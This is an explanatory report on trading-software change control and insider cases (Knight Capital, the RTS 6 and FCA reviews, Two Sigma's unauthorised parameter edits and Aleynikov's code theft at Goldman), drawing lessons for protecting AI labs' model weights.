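Knight's parent was a listed company, so its case tests how far a Sarbanes-Oxley audit covers trading software. In its annual report for 2011, Knight Capital Group concluded that its internal control over financial reporting was effective on December 31, 2011. Its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, agreed in an opinion dated February 29, 2012. According to the SEC, the router's controls had been inadequate since July 2011 at the latest, so the gaps existed on the date the opinion covered.

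The auditor might have missed them, but the next year's report makes this less likely. By then everyone knew what had happened, and management and PricewaterhouseCoopers again called the controls effective as of December 31, 2012. A repair before the year end could explain that, but Knight Capital Group also stated that its internal control over financial reporting had not materially changed during 2012. If it had regarded the router's controls as part of that system, it would probably have reported either a weakness or a repair. Instead, it discussed the event under operational risk and gave the pre-tax loss as $461.1 million.

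This fits the purpose of the audit, because as far as the auditor could tell, the accounts correctly recorded the wrong shares that the router bought. But the official definition of internal control also covers unauthorised use of a company's assets, and Knight's router committed billions of dollars to unauthorised trades, with a material effect on the accounts. If that didn't count as a failure of internal control over financial reporting, an auditor is unlikely to treat the theft of an AI lab's weights as one.

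## Two British reviews: how banks and trading firms approve changes

Knight had no written procedure for releasing code to its router. EU and UK law requires trading firms to have formal procedures for this. The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6 because it is one of the regulatory technical standards under MiFID II, the EU's main financial markets law. The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, has since reviewed how trading firms follow it. An earlier FCA review, mostly of banks and insurers, measured how often changes go wrong.

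### What RTS 6 requires

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, a person designated by senior management must authorise it. The firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from production, checking among other things that it doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm must then limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it can send orders to. The Commission wanted these limits to be cautious even when an algorithm had already worked well elsewhere. Research is largely exempt from these rules, because the authorisation and testing duties cover only algorithms that lead to orders.

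Article 11 requires a person designated by senior management to review "any proposed material change to the production environment related to algorithmic trading" before it goes live. The depth of the review "shall be proportionate to the magnitude of the proposed change". The firm also needs procedures for telling the traders in charge of an algorithm, and the compliance and risk staff, about any change in what its systems do. Article 5 requires the firm to record each material change to its trading software, including when it was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. A Sarbanes-Oxley auditor looks for much the same details in a change ticket. Article 11 doesn't expressly bar authors from reviewing their own changes, but a firm would find it hard to defend a record that names the same person as author and approver.

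The British text of Article 11, which the FCA's copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* dates from January 2021, matches what the Commission originally adopted. The latest British amendment to that chapter took effect on October 23, 2025 and changed only Article 9, on the yearly self-assessment, replacing a reference to an EU regulation with one to the FCA's rulebook. A note on the official British copy of the regulation lists all of RTS 6 for revocation under a 2023 Act, but the FCA's copy still showed it in force after the October amendment. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, issued a briefing that relies on the existing articles and that it describes as nonbinding (ESMA 2026).

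RTS 6 never defines a material change, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes it as "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm, system or strategy. Almost any edit to trading logic could fit that description. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they alter how an algorithm sets prices or quantities, move it to a new market, replace a data feed, change a risk threshold, or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns about small recalibrations that nobody checks. If a firm let its staff adjust a setting by up to 2% without review, twenty 2% increases would raise the setting by almost half.

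Once an algorithm is live, RTS 6 relies on automatic limits. Price collars and caps on the value and size of orders block obvious mistakes, and another cap applies to the number of messages the firm can send to an exchange. A throttle must switch off a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, and the system must stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Such a throttle would probably have stopped Knight's router. Alerts must reach monitoring staff within five seconds, whereas Knight's staff had to work out that an account was over its limit.

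Firms must also have what RTS 6 calls kill functionality, the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They need a way to shut down the algorithm as well, because a faulty program may keep sending new orders. They must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Knight's staff lost much of their time trying to work out where its orders were coming from.

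A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorize it, which is a form of two-party authorization.

Every year the firm must assess its own algorithms, approvals and controls. The risk function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it if the firm has such a department, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any problems identified in the report. As part of the assessment, it also tests its systems at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. RTS 6 does not require an outside auditor's opinion.

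RTS 6 covers theft much more briefly. Article 18 requires security arrangements that protect the confidentiality of data, along with yearly penetration tests, which simulate attacks on the firm's systems. The firm must identify everyone with critical access rights to its systems, limit their number and monitor what they do. It must also report material security breaches to the regulator. Article 11 requires a review of material changes to trading code, but RTS 6 requires no similar review when an employee with access copies the code.

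### Ten trading firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then asked for data and held meetings on points that needed a closer look. The review names no firms and gives few counts, so "some firms" could mean two or five. Much of the evidence was the firms' own paperwork. The FCA does not describe picking individual releases and checking whether they followed the procedure, as an auditor would.

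Most firms had a written definition of a material change and a formal process for applying it across the business. Many trained their staff in it continuously. The FCA doesn't reproduce any firm's definition, so ESMA's is the better guide to what one might contain.

Some firms required a holder of a Senior Management Function to approve every change, material or not. The FCA must approve anyone who takes such a post and can hold them personally accountable. The FCA doesn't give the firms' reasons, but one likely reason is that nobody can then avoid scrutiny by calling a change minor. It also means one accountable person knows about every change. But a manager who approves forty changes a day will read few of them closely, so the arrangement probably suits a small firm with a handful of algorithms better than one where hundreds of developers release code.

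Some firms look for changes that staff should have classed as material but didn't, which the FCA calls false negatives. The FCA doesn't describe how they search. A developer might, for example, shorten an algorithm's pause between orders from 50 milliseconds to 5 and label the edit minor because it alters one number. The algorithm may now send up to ten times as many orders. Comparing each algorithm's order rate before and after every change would reveal this within minutes. A colleague who rechecked a random tenth of the minor changes would have only a one in ten chance of catching the mislabelled edit.

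Algorithms often needed approval from several business areas before going live. At some firms, compliance staff questioned developers about how the algorithm would behave in the market. When entering a new market, many firms used algorithms that had worked for years elsewhere, but put them through the same review and approval as new ones. Firms then sent small pilot trades to the live market and studied them closely before trading more.

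Many firms also ran their pre-trade controls on an internal server, which stopped any order that breached a control from leaving the firm's internal gateway. Knight lacked this exit check, which American brokers must have under Rule 15c3-5. The check applies only to orders, so it doesn't depend on anyone having classified a change correctly. The FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms, a better result than it reported for testing or deployment. ESMA and the EU's national regulators were less satisfied when they examined pre-trade controls across the bloc in 2024, after a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. They found that most firms had the controls, but that firms often ran them differently and not always robustly.

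Most of the weaknesses the FCA found were in procedures and knowledge. Some firms had out-of-date policies or unclear steps for testing and releasing algorithms, and some had not clearly documented what a material change was. Some boards received no information about deployments. Some firms tested their algorithms but had no written testing policy, or used simulations that covered too few market conditions. Others used algorithms from outside suppliers but did not understand well how the suppliers had developed them.

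A few findings concerned the exit controls themselves. In certain firms, nobody had documented who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. A limit without an owner may work today, but nobody is responsible for noticing when it becomes too loose, or has the authority to refuse a trader who wants it raised. The FCA gave each firm individual feedback and, where it thought it appropriate, asked for a formal attestation to ensure the firm made the necessary improvements.

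### A million changes

The FCA's other review, published in 2021, covered a much wider range of companies and more than a million changes they had made to production systems in 2019. The FCA was concerned because firms reported nearly 1,000 material incidents to it that year and attributed 17% of them to change. The main sample consisted of 23 companies: eight wholesale firms, eight retail firms and seven insurers. Each supplied 18 measures, including how many changes of each type it made and how many incidents resulted. Four more firms supplied their full change and incident logs. The FCA also sent questionnaires to the firms and their board members, and held workshops.

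The firms made 35,000 changes each on average, or about 140 per working day. About 1.6% of changes caused an incident, meaning an interruption or loss of quality in a service, or a fault that could lead to one. Customers noticed 14% of these incidents. Changes caused 7.4% of all the incidents that customers noticed in 2019 but 24% of those that firms rated high severity, so failed changes tended to do more damage than other faults.

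The FCA's incident totals don't quite agree, and it doesn't explain why. If 1.6% of a million changes caused incidents, there should be at least 16,000 incidents, but the main text gives 13,767 and an annex gives nearly 20,000. The figures probably cover different groups of firms. The FCA says 14% of the 13,767 incidents affected customers, an average of 80 per firm, which implies about 24 firms. The lower total therefore probably covers the 23 firms in the main sample, which would have made about 860,000 changes at a 1.6% incident rate. The larger totals probably include the four firms that supplied full logs. Dividing the two incident totals by a million changes gives rates of about 1.4% and 2%.

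Firms classed nearly 68,000 changes as major, meaning high risk or high impact, and these caused 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8%. On the estimate of 860,000 changes, major ones made up about 8% of the total and caused about 19% of the incidents, so roughly four in five incidents came from changes not classed as major.

One of the firms' key controls on major changes was the change advisory board, a group that assesses, authorises and schedules changes. These boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none in 2019. The FCA suspected that many boards did more to schedule changes than to check their quality. The workload makes this plausible. The 23 firms had 68,000 major changes in the year, an average of nearly 3,000 per firm, or about 57 a week. A board that met for two hours a week and saw all of them would have about two minutes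 for each.

The FCA's figures don't show whether review prevents incidents, even though the changes with the most review went wrong most often. Firms give major changes more review because they are harder, and workshop attendees blamed their higher failure rate on their complexity and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller pieces. Nobody knows how often these changes would have failed without a board. The boards prevented more than a third of the incidents if the rate would otherwise have been 6%, and none if it would have been 3.8% anyway.

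A high approval rate is also ambiguous. It may mean that engineers who expect hard questions prepare better or drop weak proposals before the meeting, or that the board approves changes without reading them. A firm could test this by submitting a deliberately flawed change that it does not intend to release and seeing whether the board objects. Based on what workshop attendees told it, the FCA recommended choosing board members carefully so that people with both technical and business knowledge would examine each proposal.

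Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates than those with long release cycles. A small change is easier to review, and if it breaks something, staff know where to look and have less to undo. Firms that released more often also had better tools. Of those that released changes at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated their deployment, which would help them avoid the kind of copying error a Knight technician made.

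The evidence for small releases is weaker than it looks, however. Part of the FCA's measure of success was the number of incidents per change, which falls when a firm splits the same work into more changes, even if just as many incidents occur. If a firm releases ten features together and one breaks the service, its failure rate is one in one. If it releases them separately and the same feature breaks, the rate is one in ten, although customers suffered the same outage. The measure also took account of how severe and how long incidents were, so this can't explain everything. But the faster firms also tended to have less old technology, which the FCA separately linked to fewer failures, and 23 firms are too few to tell the causes apart. Firms that did more of their development by DevOps, in which the same engineers write and run the software, had slightly higher failure rates, but the FCA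 thought the sample too small for a definite conclusion.

### Keeping both speed and control

A firm that makes 140 changes per working day can't hold a meeting about each one. The FCA's reviews suggest that firms sort changes by how much harm each could do, put most of their reviewing effort into the dangerous ones, and let routine changes go ahead under a standing rule. The FCA's 2021 glossary calls such a routine change a "standard change", meaning one that is low risk and relatively common, follows a set procedure and is approved in advance. After one review of the procedure, staff can use it as often as they like.

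A trading firm might, for example, pre-approve adding new shares to an algorithm that already trades hundreds of others. The standing rule could require that each new share trades at least $50 million a day, that the algorithm's position in it stays below $200,000, and that nothing else changes. A release tool can check these conditions in less than a second. If a developer requests a $2 million position, the change falls outside the rule, so the tool blocks it and sends the request to a reviewer.

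The size of an edit is a poor basis for classifying changes. Thousands of new lines in a monthly report are fairly harmless, whereas Knight's programmers caused much of the danger by giving one old flag a new meaning. A size limit also encourages people to stay just under it, and someone at the hedge fund Two Sigma evaded such a threshold. ESMA's definition is better because it depends on whether a change may alter how the algorithm behaves or how much risk it carries. The person who classifies a change shouldn't be able to benefit from misclassifying it, so a tool or a colleague should check the label.

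Sorting changes by risk will still fail sometimes. In the FCA's 2019 figures, about 1.4% of the changes not classed as major caused incidents. At that rate, a firm that made 35,000 changes, with the same share of major ones, would have had about 450 incidents from changes it considered less risky. This is tolerable only if something else limits the damage. At a trading firm the gateway does so, and a firm with a strict gateway can grant standing approvals more freely.

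Some small edits need the fullest review because the rest of the system depends on them. A developer who can rewrite the standing rule can approve anything, and a trader who can raise the gateway's limits can make the gateway useless. RTS 6 gives some support for treating these edits as material, since Article 7 counts risk control systems as part of production. That definition formally applies to the testing rules, but if Article 11 uses "production" in the same way, loosening a limit needs prior review just as rewriting the trading code does.

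Firms also need a faster route for emergencies, and staff can abuse it. The FCA counted over 33,000 emergency changes in 2019, usually 3% to 5% of a firm's total, though some firms classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. On average 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other types of change. The FCA warned that the true rate may be higher, because the firm often had an incident open already and might not record another. If one in five of a firm's changes is an emergency, either its systems are very unreliable or its staff are labelling ordinary changes as emergencies to get them approved faster. A colleague should review each emergency change the next day, as the auditor in the billing example would expect.

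American bank regulators also want scrutiny to match the stakes, although they no longer insist on it. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on the statistical and economic models that banks use to estimate things like loan losses. Under the new guidance, banks would generally validate a model before its first use, monitor it afterwards, and have independent experts with enough standing to get it changed. How often they revalidate it depends partly on how often and how much they change it. None of this is compulsory, since "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion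 in assets, and it excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which can act on its own. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Until they issue further guidance, banks have to decide for themselves how to approve changes to such models.

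## Two Sigma, 2019–2023: model parameters outside the approval process

Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager in New York, controlled releases of code much more tightly than Knight Capital did. Its researchers wrote models, the programs that forecast prices, but only its engineers could release that code into live trading. But the models also read numbers called parameters from a database, and many staff could edit those numbers freely. Changing a parameter can change what a model does while its code stays the same. The SEC found that one researcher used this access to make unauthorised changes to fourteen models, starting in November 2021. An AI model's weights are parameters too, so an AI lab has more to learn from this case than from Knight's.

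On January 16, 2025, the SEC (2025) announced a settlement with Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers. It said they had failed to reasonably address weaknesses that their own employees had identified in or before March 2019. The companies agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC brought the case under the Investment Advisers Act rather than Sarbanes-Oxley because Two Sigma is privately owned. Under that Act, a firm that manages other people's money owes them a duty of care, and it can breach that duty even if its accounts are accurate.

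### The Jar and the database

According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma kept its model code in a protected file called the Jar. A modeler could write a new version, but an engineer had to release it, so no modeler could change a live model's code alone. This separation of duties worked as long as the Jar held everything that determined how a model behaved.

A simple forecasting model might multiply twenty inputs by twenty coefficients, which a programmer can type into the code. A machine-learning model may have millions of parameters, which a training program calculates from past data and may recalculate often. These outgrew the Jar, so Two Sigma moved them to a database called celFS, and the code in the Jar looked them up there. The move was reasonable engineering, but the Jar's restrictions did not apply to the database. Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*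 reports the SEC's finding that numerous employees had unfettered access to it.

At Two Sigma, a new model needed a full review before it could trade, but a change to an existing model could get a lighter review if it fell below what the firm called a "smallness" threshold. Like the definitions of material change at the trading firms the FCA reviewed, the threshold was supposed to save reviewers' time for important changes.

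Neither review covered a direct edit to celFS. Both applied to changes submitted for release, and a modeler could edit the database without submitting anything. The live model then used the new number the next time it read from the database. The threshold didn't help, because nobody measured the edit against it.

### What one number can do

A firm with a good model gains little from a second one that makes the same forecasts. City News Service reports that Two Sigma required new models to be "uncorrelated" with its existing ones. One way to do this is to subtract from a new model's forecast the part that existing models already predict. A decorrelation parameter sets how much to subtract.

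Here is an invented example with four shares. The existing model predicts that A and B will each beat the market by 10 points, where a point is a hundredth of a percent, and that C and D will each trail it by 10. Before any subtraction, the new model's forecasts are +10, +6, −6 and −10. They consist of 0.8 times the existing forecast plus a small new view of +2, −2, +2 and −2. The code calculates

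new forecast = raw forecast − d × 0.8 × existing forecast

where d is the decorrelation parameter. The fund adds the two models' forecasts and holds $1 million of a share for each point of the total. A negative position is a bet that the share will fall.

| Share | Existing forecast | New forecast, d = 1 | New forecast, d = 0 | Position, d = 1 | Position, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +2 | +10 | $12m | $20m |
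| B | +10 | −2 | +6 | $8m | $16m |
| C | −10 | +2 | −6 | −$8m | −$16m |
| D | −10 | −2 | −10 | −$12m | −$20m |

When d is 1, the new model contributes only its own signal. When someone sets d to 0, it mostly duplicates the existing model, and the correlation between the two forecasts rises from zero to 0.97. The fund's total positions grow from $40 million to $72 million. The code is identical in both cases, so an engineer comparing the released program with the approved one would find no difference.

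Suppose A and B then rise by 1% while C and D fall by 1%. The fund makes $720,000 instead of $400,000. If the prices move the other way, it loses $720,000 instead of $400,000. The new model also looks much better on the good day, because its own positions earn $320,000 with d at 0 and would have earned nothing with d at 1. But the firm could have earned almost as much by enlarging the existing model's positions, without paying anyone for a new model.

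An overall limit on the fund's size wouldn't fix this. If the fund could hold only $40 million in total, it would shrink the positions in proportion, to about $11.1 million of A and $8.9 million of B. The gap between A and B, which comes entirely from the new model, would fall from $4 million to $2.2 million. The fund would take no extra risk overall, but it would lose nearly half of the new model's effect on its positions.

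### From the first warning to the discovery

Employees had recognised the weaknesses by March 2019, two years and eight months before the first unauthorised change. The firm then had only to decide who would lose access to celFS and how modelers would work without it.

In May 2022, six months after the unauthorised changes began, someone accidentally overwrote parameters in celFS. Two Sigma responded by having staff request edits through a ticket system from June, but the people handling the tickets made the edits without reviewing them. Comparing the parameters of every live model with the approved versions at that point would probably have uncovered the unauthorised changes.

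A ticket is still useful because it records who asked for what and when, and makes an accidental overwrite less likely. But a request to set d to 0 would have gone through, because nobody handling it was responsible for checking how the change would affect the forecasts. A Sarbanes-Oxley auditor who sampled forty of these tickets could have found a dated request for each one, but would then have had to ask who had approved it and on what evidence.

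The firm discovered the changes in August 2023, after it began monitoring. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Money Stuff's *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator* (2023), reported that executives became aware that summer because some models' forecasts were more correlated than expected. Both accounts could be true, since unusual correlations would give a firm reason to check the parameters. City News Service suggests that the researcher's boast on a Chinese social network about his pay also drew attention to his work. The post seems a less likely cause, because it went up in January 2023, about seven months before the firm acted.

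The losses would have been hard to spot in daily results. The changes cost some funds about $165 million over roughly 440 trading days, or around $375,000 a day, at a firm that managed more than $60 billion. Knight lost about $10 million a minute. Pre-trade controls like the one Knight lacked can stop a model from trading far too much. They would not have caught these changes, because the approved program was sending orders of plausible sizes, based on a forecast that the firm had not approved.

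Two Sigma's founders were also at odds during these years. According to Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire’s Two Bitter Wars*, John Overdeck oversaw the modelers and David Siegel the engineers who built the systems. Locking celFS would have restricted Overdeck's staff and given Siegel's staff more work and authority. Mint reports that the firm told investors in March 2023 that the dispute was affecting employees' ability to fully carry out key research and engineering initiatives. The dispute may help explain the delay, but this is a guess, and the warnings date from well before that disclosure. A firm can make such a fix easier by giving one person authority over both groups for anything that affects live models.

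### Gains for some funds, losses for others

The SEC found that the changes caused over $400 million of overperformance in some funds and about $165 million of underperformance in others. The Journal's earlier figures were $450 million and $170 million. Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the SEC's investigation. Including the penalty, the episode cost Two Sigma at least $255 million.

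On these figures the clients and funds were better off overall, but the gains and losses went to different people. According to the Journal, the funds that gained included some in which the firm's executives and employees invested, while clients bore most of the losses. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone chose the funds because insiders had invested in them.

The gains also don't show that the changes were good. As the four-share example shows, copying an existing forecast increases profits when the forecast is right and losses when it is wrong, and over 21 months luck can easily decide which happens more often. In his column, Matt Levine thought the changes had presumably improved returns for a while but also increased risk. In any case, clients had hired Two Sigma to follow its intended strategies. The gains some of them made affect the size of the repayment, but a supervisor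 can learn almost nothing from those gains about whether the control worked.

The settlement also covered a separate violation of the SEC's whistleblower protection rule. Employees had spotted the model parameter problem more than four years before the firm dealt with it, and staff in that position need to be free to take their concerns to a regulator.

### The case against Jian Wu

The findings in the SEC's January 2025 order concern Two Sigma, which settled, and do not decide the case against the researcher, Jian Wu, who was not a party to the settlement. On September 11, 2025, the SEC sued Wu and federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with crimes. Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) describes these as parallel actions over one scheme.

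The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu secretly manipulated at least fourteen models that he had created or helped create. He allegedly told Two Sigma that the models' forecasts were unique, when his changes had made them effectively replicate the forecasts of other models. The SEC says this led the firm to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that it had not intended. The agency wants Wu to give up his gains, pay a penalty and stay out of the investment advice business.

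Wu faces up to 20 years in prison on each of three criminal charges, which are securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* alleges that he got models approved and then covertly changed their parameters. It also alleges that he secretly tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. If so, even the full review of a new model relied on misleading evidence. After the firm uncovered the scheme, he allegedly made more unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones.

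Wu has disputed the firm's account. In December 2023 he asked a New York court to make Two Sigma name the employees who had spoken to investors and journalists about him, so that he could sue them for defamation. According to Mint, his petition blamed any loss on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's order supports his claim about the controls. Whether colleagues also made unapproved changes is important to his defence because the charges depend on deception, not just a breach of procedure. Caixin Global's *Chinese Ex-Employee of US Hedge Fund Two Sigma Faces Fraud Charges* (2025) says that in August 2023 he admitted making changes without approval, which would be consistent with his petition's argument that such changes were normal.

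Someone close to the matter gave the Journal another defence, that Wu had changed the models' calibration but not the models themselves. Calibration, the adjustment of a model's parameters to fit data or a target, can be more routine than a design change, but it can still have a large effect. In the four-share example, changing d, a calibration setting, turns an independent model into a near copy. Aaron Brown, a veteran of quantitative finance who had no knowledge of the case, told the Journal that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both calibration and model changes.

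Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and Caixin Global reports that he returned to China in 2023. Neither the authorities nor the press appear to have reported an arrest, a plea or a trial by early December 2026. The criminal case is before Judge Paul Gardephe, and prosecutors also want to seize Wu's apartment, according to OT Downtown's *Feds Seek to Seize UES Condo from Chinese Whiz*. The accusations remain untested, and such charges can fail. *Quant Trader Acquitted Of Stealing Lucrative Trade Secrets* (Brush, 2026) reported on December 3 that a Manhattan jury had acquitted a different quant trader in a code-theft case.

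### Pay that rewarded the copy

According to Mint, Wu's petition said that Two Sigma paid him $4.2 million for 2020 and $2.8 million for 2021, and his pay for 2022 was about $23 million. Prosecutors say his 2022 pay was inflated because the firm believed the results his changes had produced. Even if a court clears him, the arrangement was risky, because modelers earned more when their models seemed to contribute more, and they could edit the numbers that determined the contribution.

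Firms need to pay researchers for good models, so removing the incentive isn't practical, but they can measure a model's contribution differently. Someone outside the modeler's team could take the forecasts the live model sent, subtract what the other models had already predicted, and base the researcher's pay on the remainder. In the four-share example, the remainder is the same whether d is 1 or 0, because the subtraction removes the copied part either way. The researcher would therefore gain nothing by changing d. The calculation has to use forecasts from live trading, because a figure based on the modeler's own tests would be open to the kind of manipulation prosecutors allege.

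Deferring part of a bonus also helps, because some frauds come to light only after a year or two. City News Service reports that Wu lost about $8 million in performance grants for 2021 and 2022 but kept about $17.8 million in cash bonuses. It says the SEC cancelled the grants, but Two Sigma more likely did, since an employer ordinarily controls such awards. Only about 31% of the total could still be cancelled when the firm found out. An unusual jump in pay could also prompt a check. Before approving a bonus eight times the previous year's, for example, a firm could have an engineer compare the researcher's live models with their approved versions, which would take perhaps a day.

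### Matching changes to approvals

Two Sigma could have caught the first unauthorised change within a day by comparing the parameters in use with the approved ones. When a reviewer approves a model, a tool can record a hash of its code and a hash of its parameters. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. Each morning, before the model trades, a separate program computes both hashes again and blocks the model from starting if either has changed. Setting d to 0 would change the parameters' hash but not the code's, so the model would not start.

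As in the billing audit, the comparison has to start from the database's own log, because an edit made without a ticket won't appear among the tickets. The firm also needs to check that the value in each request matches the value in the database, since a modeler might get approval to change d from 1 to 0.9 and then enter 0.

Hash checks work poorly for models that a firm retrains often, because retraining is supposed to change the parameters. If the model retrains every night, the check will fail every morning and staff will soon learn to override it. The firm can instead approve the training program, its data sources and its settings, and let an automated job produce the new parameters and register their hash. Modelers must not be able to alter that job or write to its output. The few settings that people choose by hand, such as d, don't need to change when the model retrains, so they can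 stay in the protected file with the code. With this arrangement, Two Sigma could have moved its millions of learned parameters to celFS while keeping the hand-chosen settings in the Jar.

An approved training job can still produce a bad model, so the firm also needs to check what the new parameters do. It can run the old and new versions on the same past days and compare their forecasts. In the four-share example, the correlation between the new model's forecasts before and after the edit is 0.24. If the firm allowed the lighter review only for correlations above, say, 0.98, this edit would go to full review. The firm should compare each new version with the last one that had a full review, so that small edits can't add up unnoticed. Reviewers should choose the past days and keep them secret from the modeler, which would make it much harder to rig the test.

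None of this has to slow research down. Modelers have to change parameters all day when they experiment, but they can do that on a separate copy of the database. The live models would read from another copy that only the release tool can write to. A modeler who wanted to try d at 0 could do so in a minute, see that the forecasts were nearly the same as the existing model's, and drop the idea.

Some administrators will still need write access to the live copy to repair it when it breaks. The firm should therefore keep the log of edits on a system that neither they nor the modelers can change, and cut off a suspect's access before questioning them. If the prosecutors are right that Wu altered parameters again after Two Sigma discovered his earlier changes, he still had a way to do it, and investigators would have needed a log he couldn't alter to tell the original changes from the later ones.

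## Goldman Sachs and Citadel: employees who copied trading code

On his last afternoon at Goldman Sachs in 2009, the programmer Sergey Aleynikov copied much of the code behind the bank's high-frequency trading system, which trades automatically on decisions made in fractions of a second. He changed nothing there, whereas prosecutors accuse Jian Wu of changing Two Sigma's models without permission. In 2011 Citadel, a trading firm in Chicago, caught the engineer Yihao Ben Pu, who had been copying the output of its prediction models for months. Both men had permission to read much of what they took.

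### Aleynikov's last afternoon

Some of Goldman's programs processed prices from the exchanges and executed trades, and others decided what to trade. The rest, known as infrastructure, moved information around the system and monitored its performance. Aleynikov worked on infrastructure, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2d Cir. 2012). He earned $400,000, the highest pay in his group of 25 programmers. In April 2009 he accepted an offer of more than $1 million a year from Teza Technologies, a Chicago start-up with no trading system of its own. Teza's founder wanted one working within six months, though building one usually takes a team years.

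At about 5:20 p.m. on June 5, just before his going-away party, Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of Goldman's source code to a server in Germany. The code included a substantial part of the infrastructure and some of the trading algorithms. He then downloaded it at home and took some of it to a meeting at Teza in July. He told the FBI that he had wanted to collect open-source software. The upload contained some, but far more of the files were Goldman's own.

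The code was useful to a start-up even though most of it wasn't used to choose trades. One program, the Order Book Builder, turned the stream of orders from the exchanges into an up-to-date picture of the market. Navin Kumar, who had spent a year and a half to two years writing it, testified that software Aleynikov put in Teza's online code repository had the same design, including roughly a dozen decisions that Kumar remembered making. *People v. Aleynikov*, the New York Court of Appeals' 2018 decision, recounts this testimony and quotes a witness who said that a developer with the code "would have the answer in the back of the book". However, the trial judge found no evidence that Teza had earned anything from the code.

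### How Goldman found out

Goldman's protections included a firewall against outsiders, access to the code only for staff with a reason to use it, blocks on some outgoing transfers and monitoring of others, and a confidentiality agreement, according to the federal indictment in *United States v. Aleynikov* (Southern District of New York, 2010). The access limit was loose. The grand jury alleged that Aleynikov copied algorithms for valuing stock options, which he had never worked on.

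The block on outgoing transfers failed because it relied on a list of forbidden websites. Goldman generally blocked sites where programmers store code, but had overlooked the German one. A list of permitted sites is safer because it also blocks sites nobody has thought about. But it annoys programmers, who look things up online all day, so a firm might apply it only to machines with access to the trading code.

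Goldman also knew that Aleynikov was leaving and still let him read everything until his last afternoon. A firm that puts departing staff on garden leave can withdraw their access the day they resign. Doing this in April would have stopped the June 5 upload, but not the earlier copying alleged by the grand jury, which said he had been sending code home throughout his two years at the bank, by e-mail and, at least once in 2007, on a portable media player. In the later New York trial, the jury could not agree on a charge about an earlier date.

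The bank's security staff found the uploads in late June, about three weeks after he had left. According to eWeek, which drew on an FBI affidavit, Goldman had begun monitoring large uploads of this kind only in the preceding weeks. Two transfers on June 5 were a little over 13 and 4.5 megabytes. *FBI nabs programmer accused of stealing trading code* (Finextra, 2009) reported the FBI's first account, which described at least four transfers totalling 32 megabytes. That total probably includes uploads that the grand jury dated to the evening of June 4.

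A limit on the size of single transfers isn't enough. An alarm at 10 megabytes would have caught only one of the two June 5 uploads, and an alarm at 20 would have caught neither. A weekly limit of 10 or 20 megabytes on the total each person sends out would have caught them.

Aleynikov had tried to remove the traces from his computer, but Goldman kept a copy of the record on its network, and investigators used it to reconstruct what he had done. The FBI arrested him on July 3, four weeks after the upload, as he returned from Chicago. Goldman had failed to prevent the copying and detected it only after he had left, but prosecutors acted quickly once Goldman called them. By the time of his arrest, the code was on his home computers, and he had put some of Goldman's trading software in Teza's code repository.

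### Three federal charges

Federal prosecutors charged Aleynikov under three laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation or beyond it. The judge dismissed that charge before trial because Goldman had authorised him to use the computer and he had stayed within that permission. She read the law as not covering employees who misuse information they are allowed to see. The Supreme Court read it similarly in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who took money to search a database. The law is therefore hard to use against an employee who steals code he was allowed to read.

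A jury convicted Aleynikov on the other two charges in December 2010, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. He had served about a year when the Second Circuit reversed both convictions in February 2012, the day after hearing his appeal. It published its reasons in April.

The National Stolen Property Act forbids moving stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth $5,000 or more across state lines. The judges held that goods have to be physical when the thief takes them. Aleynikov had taken no disc or paper from Goldman, and later saving the code on his own laptop did not make it stolen goods. Goldman also never lost the use of its code. The judges accepted that such code is usually worth far more than anything it is stored on, but declined to extend an old statute to cover it.

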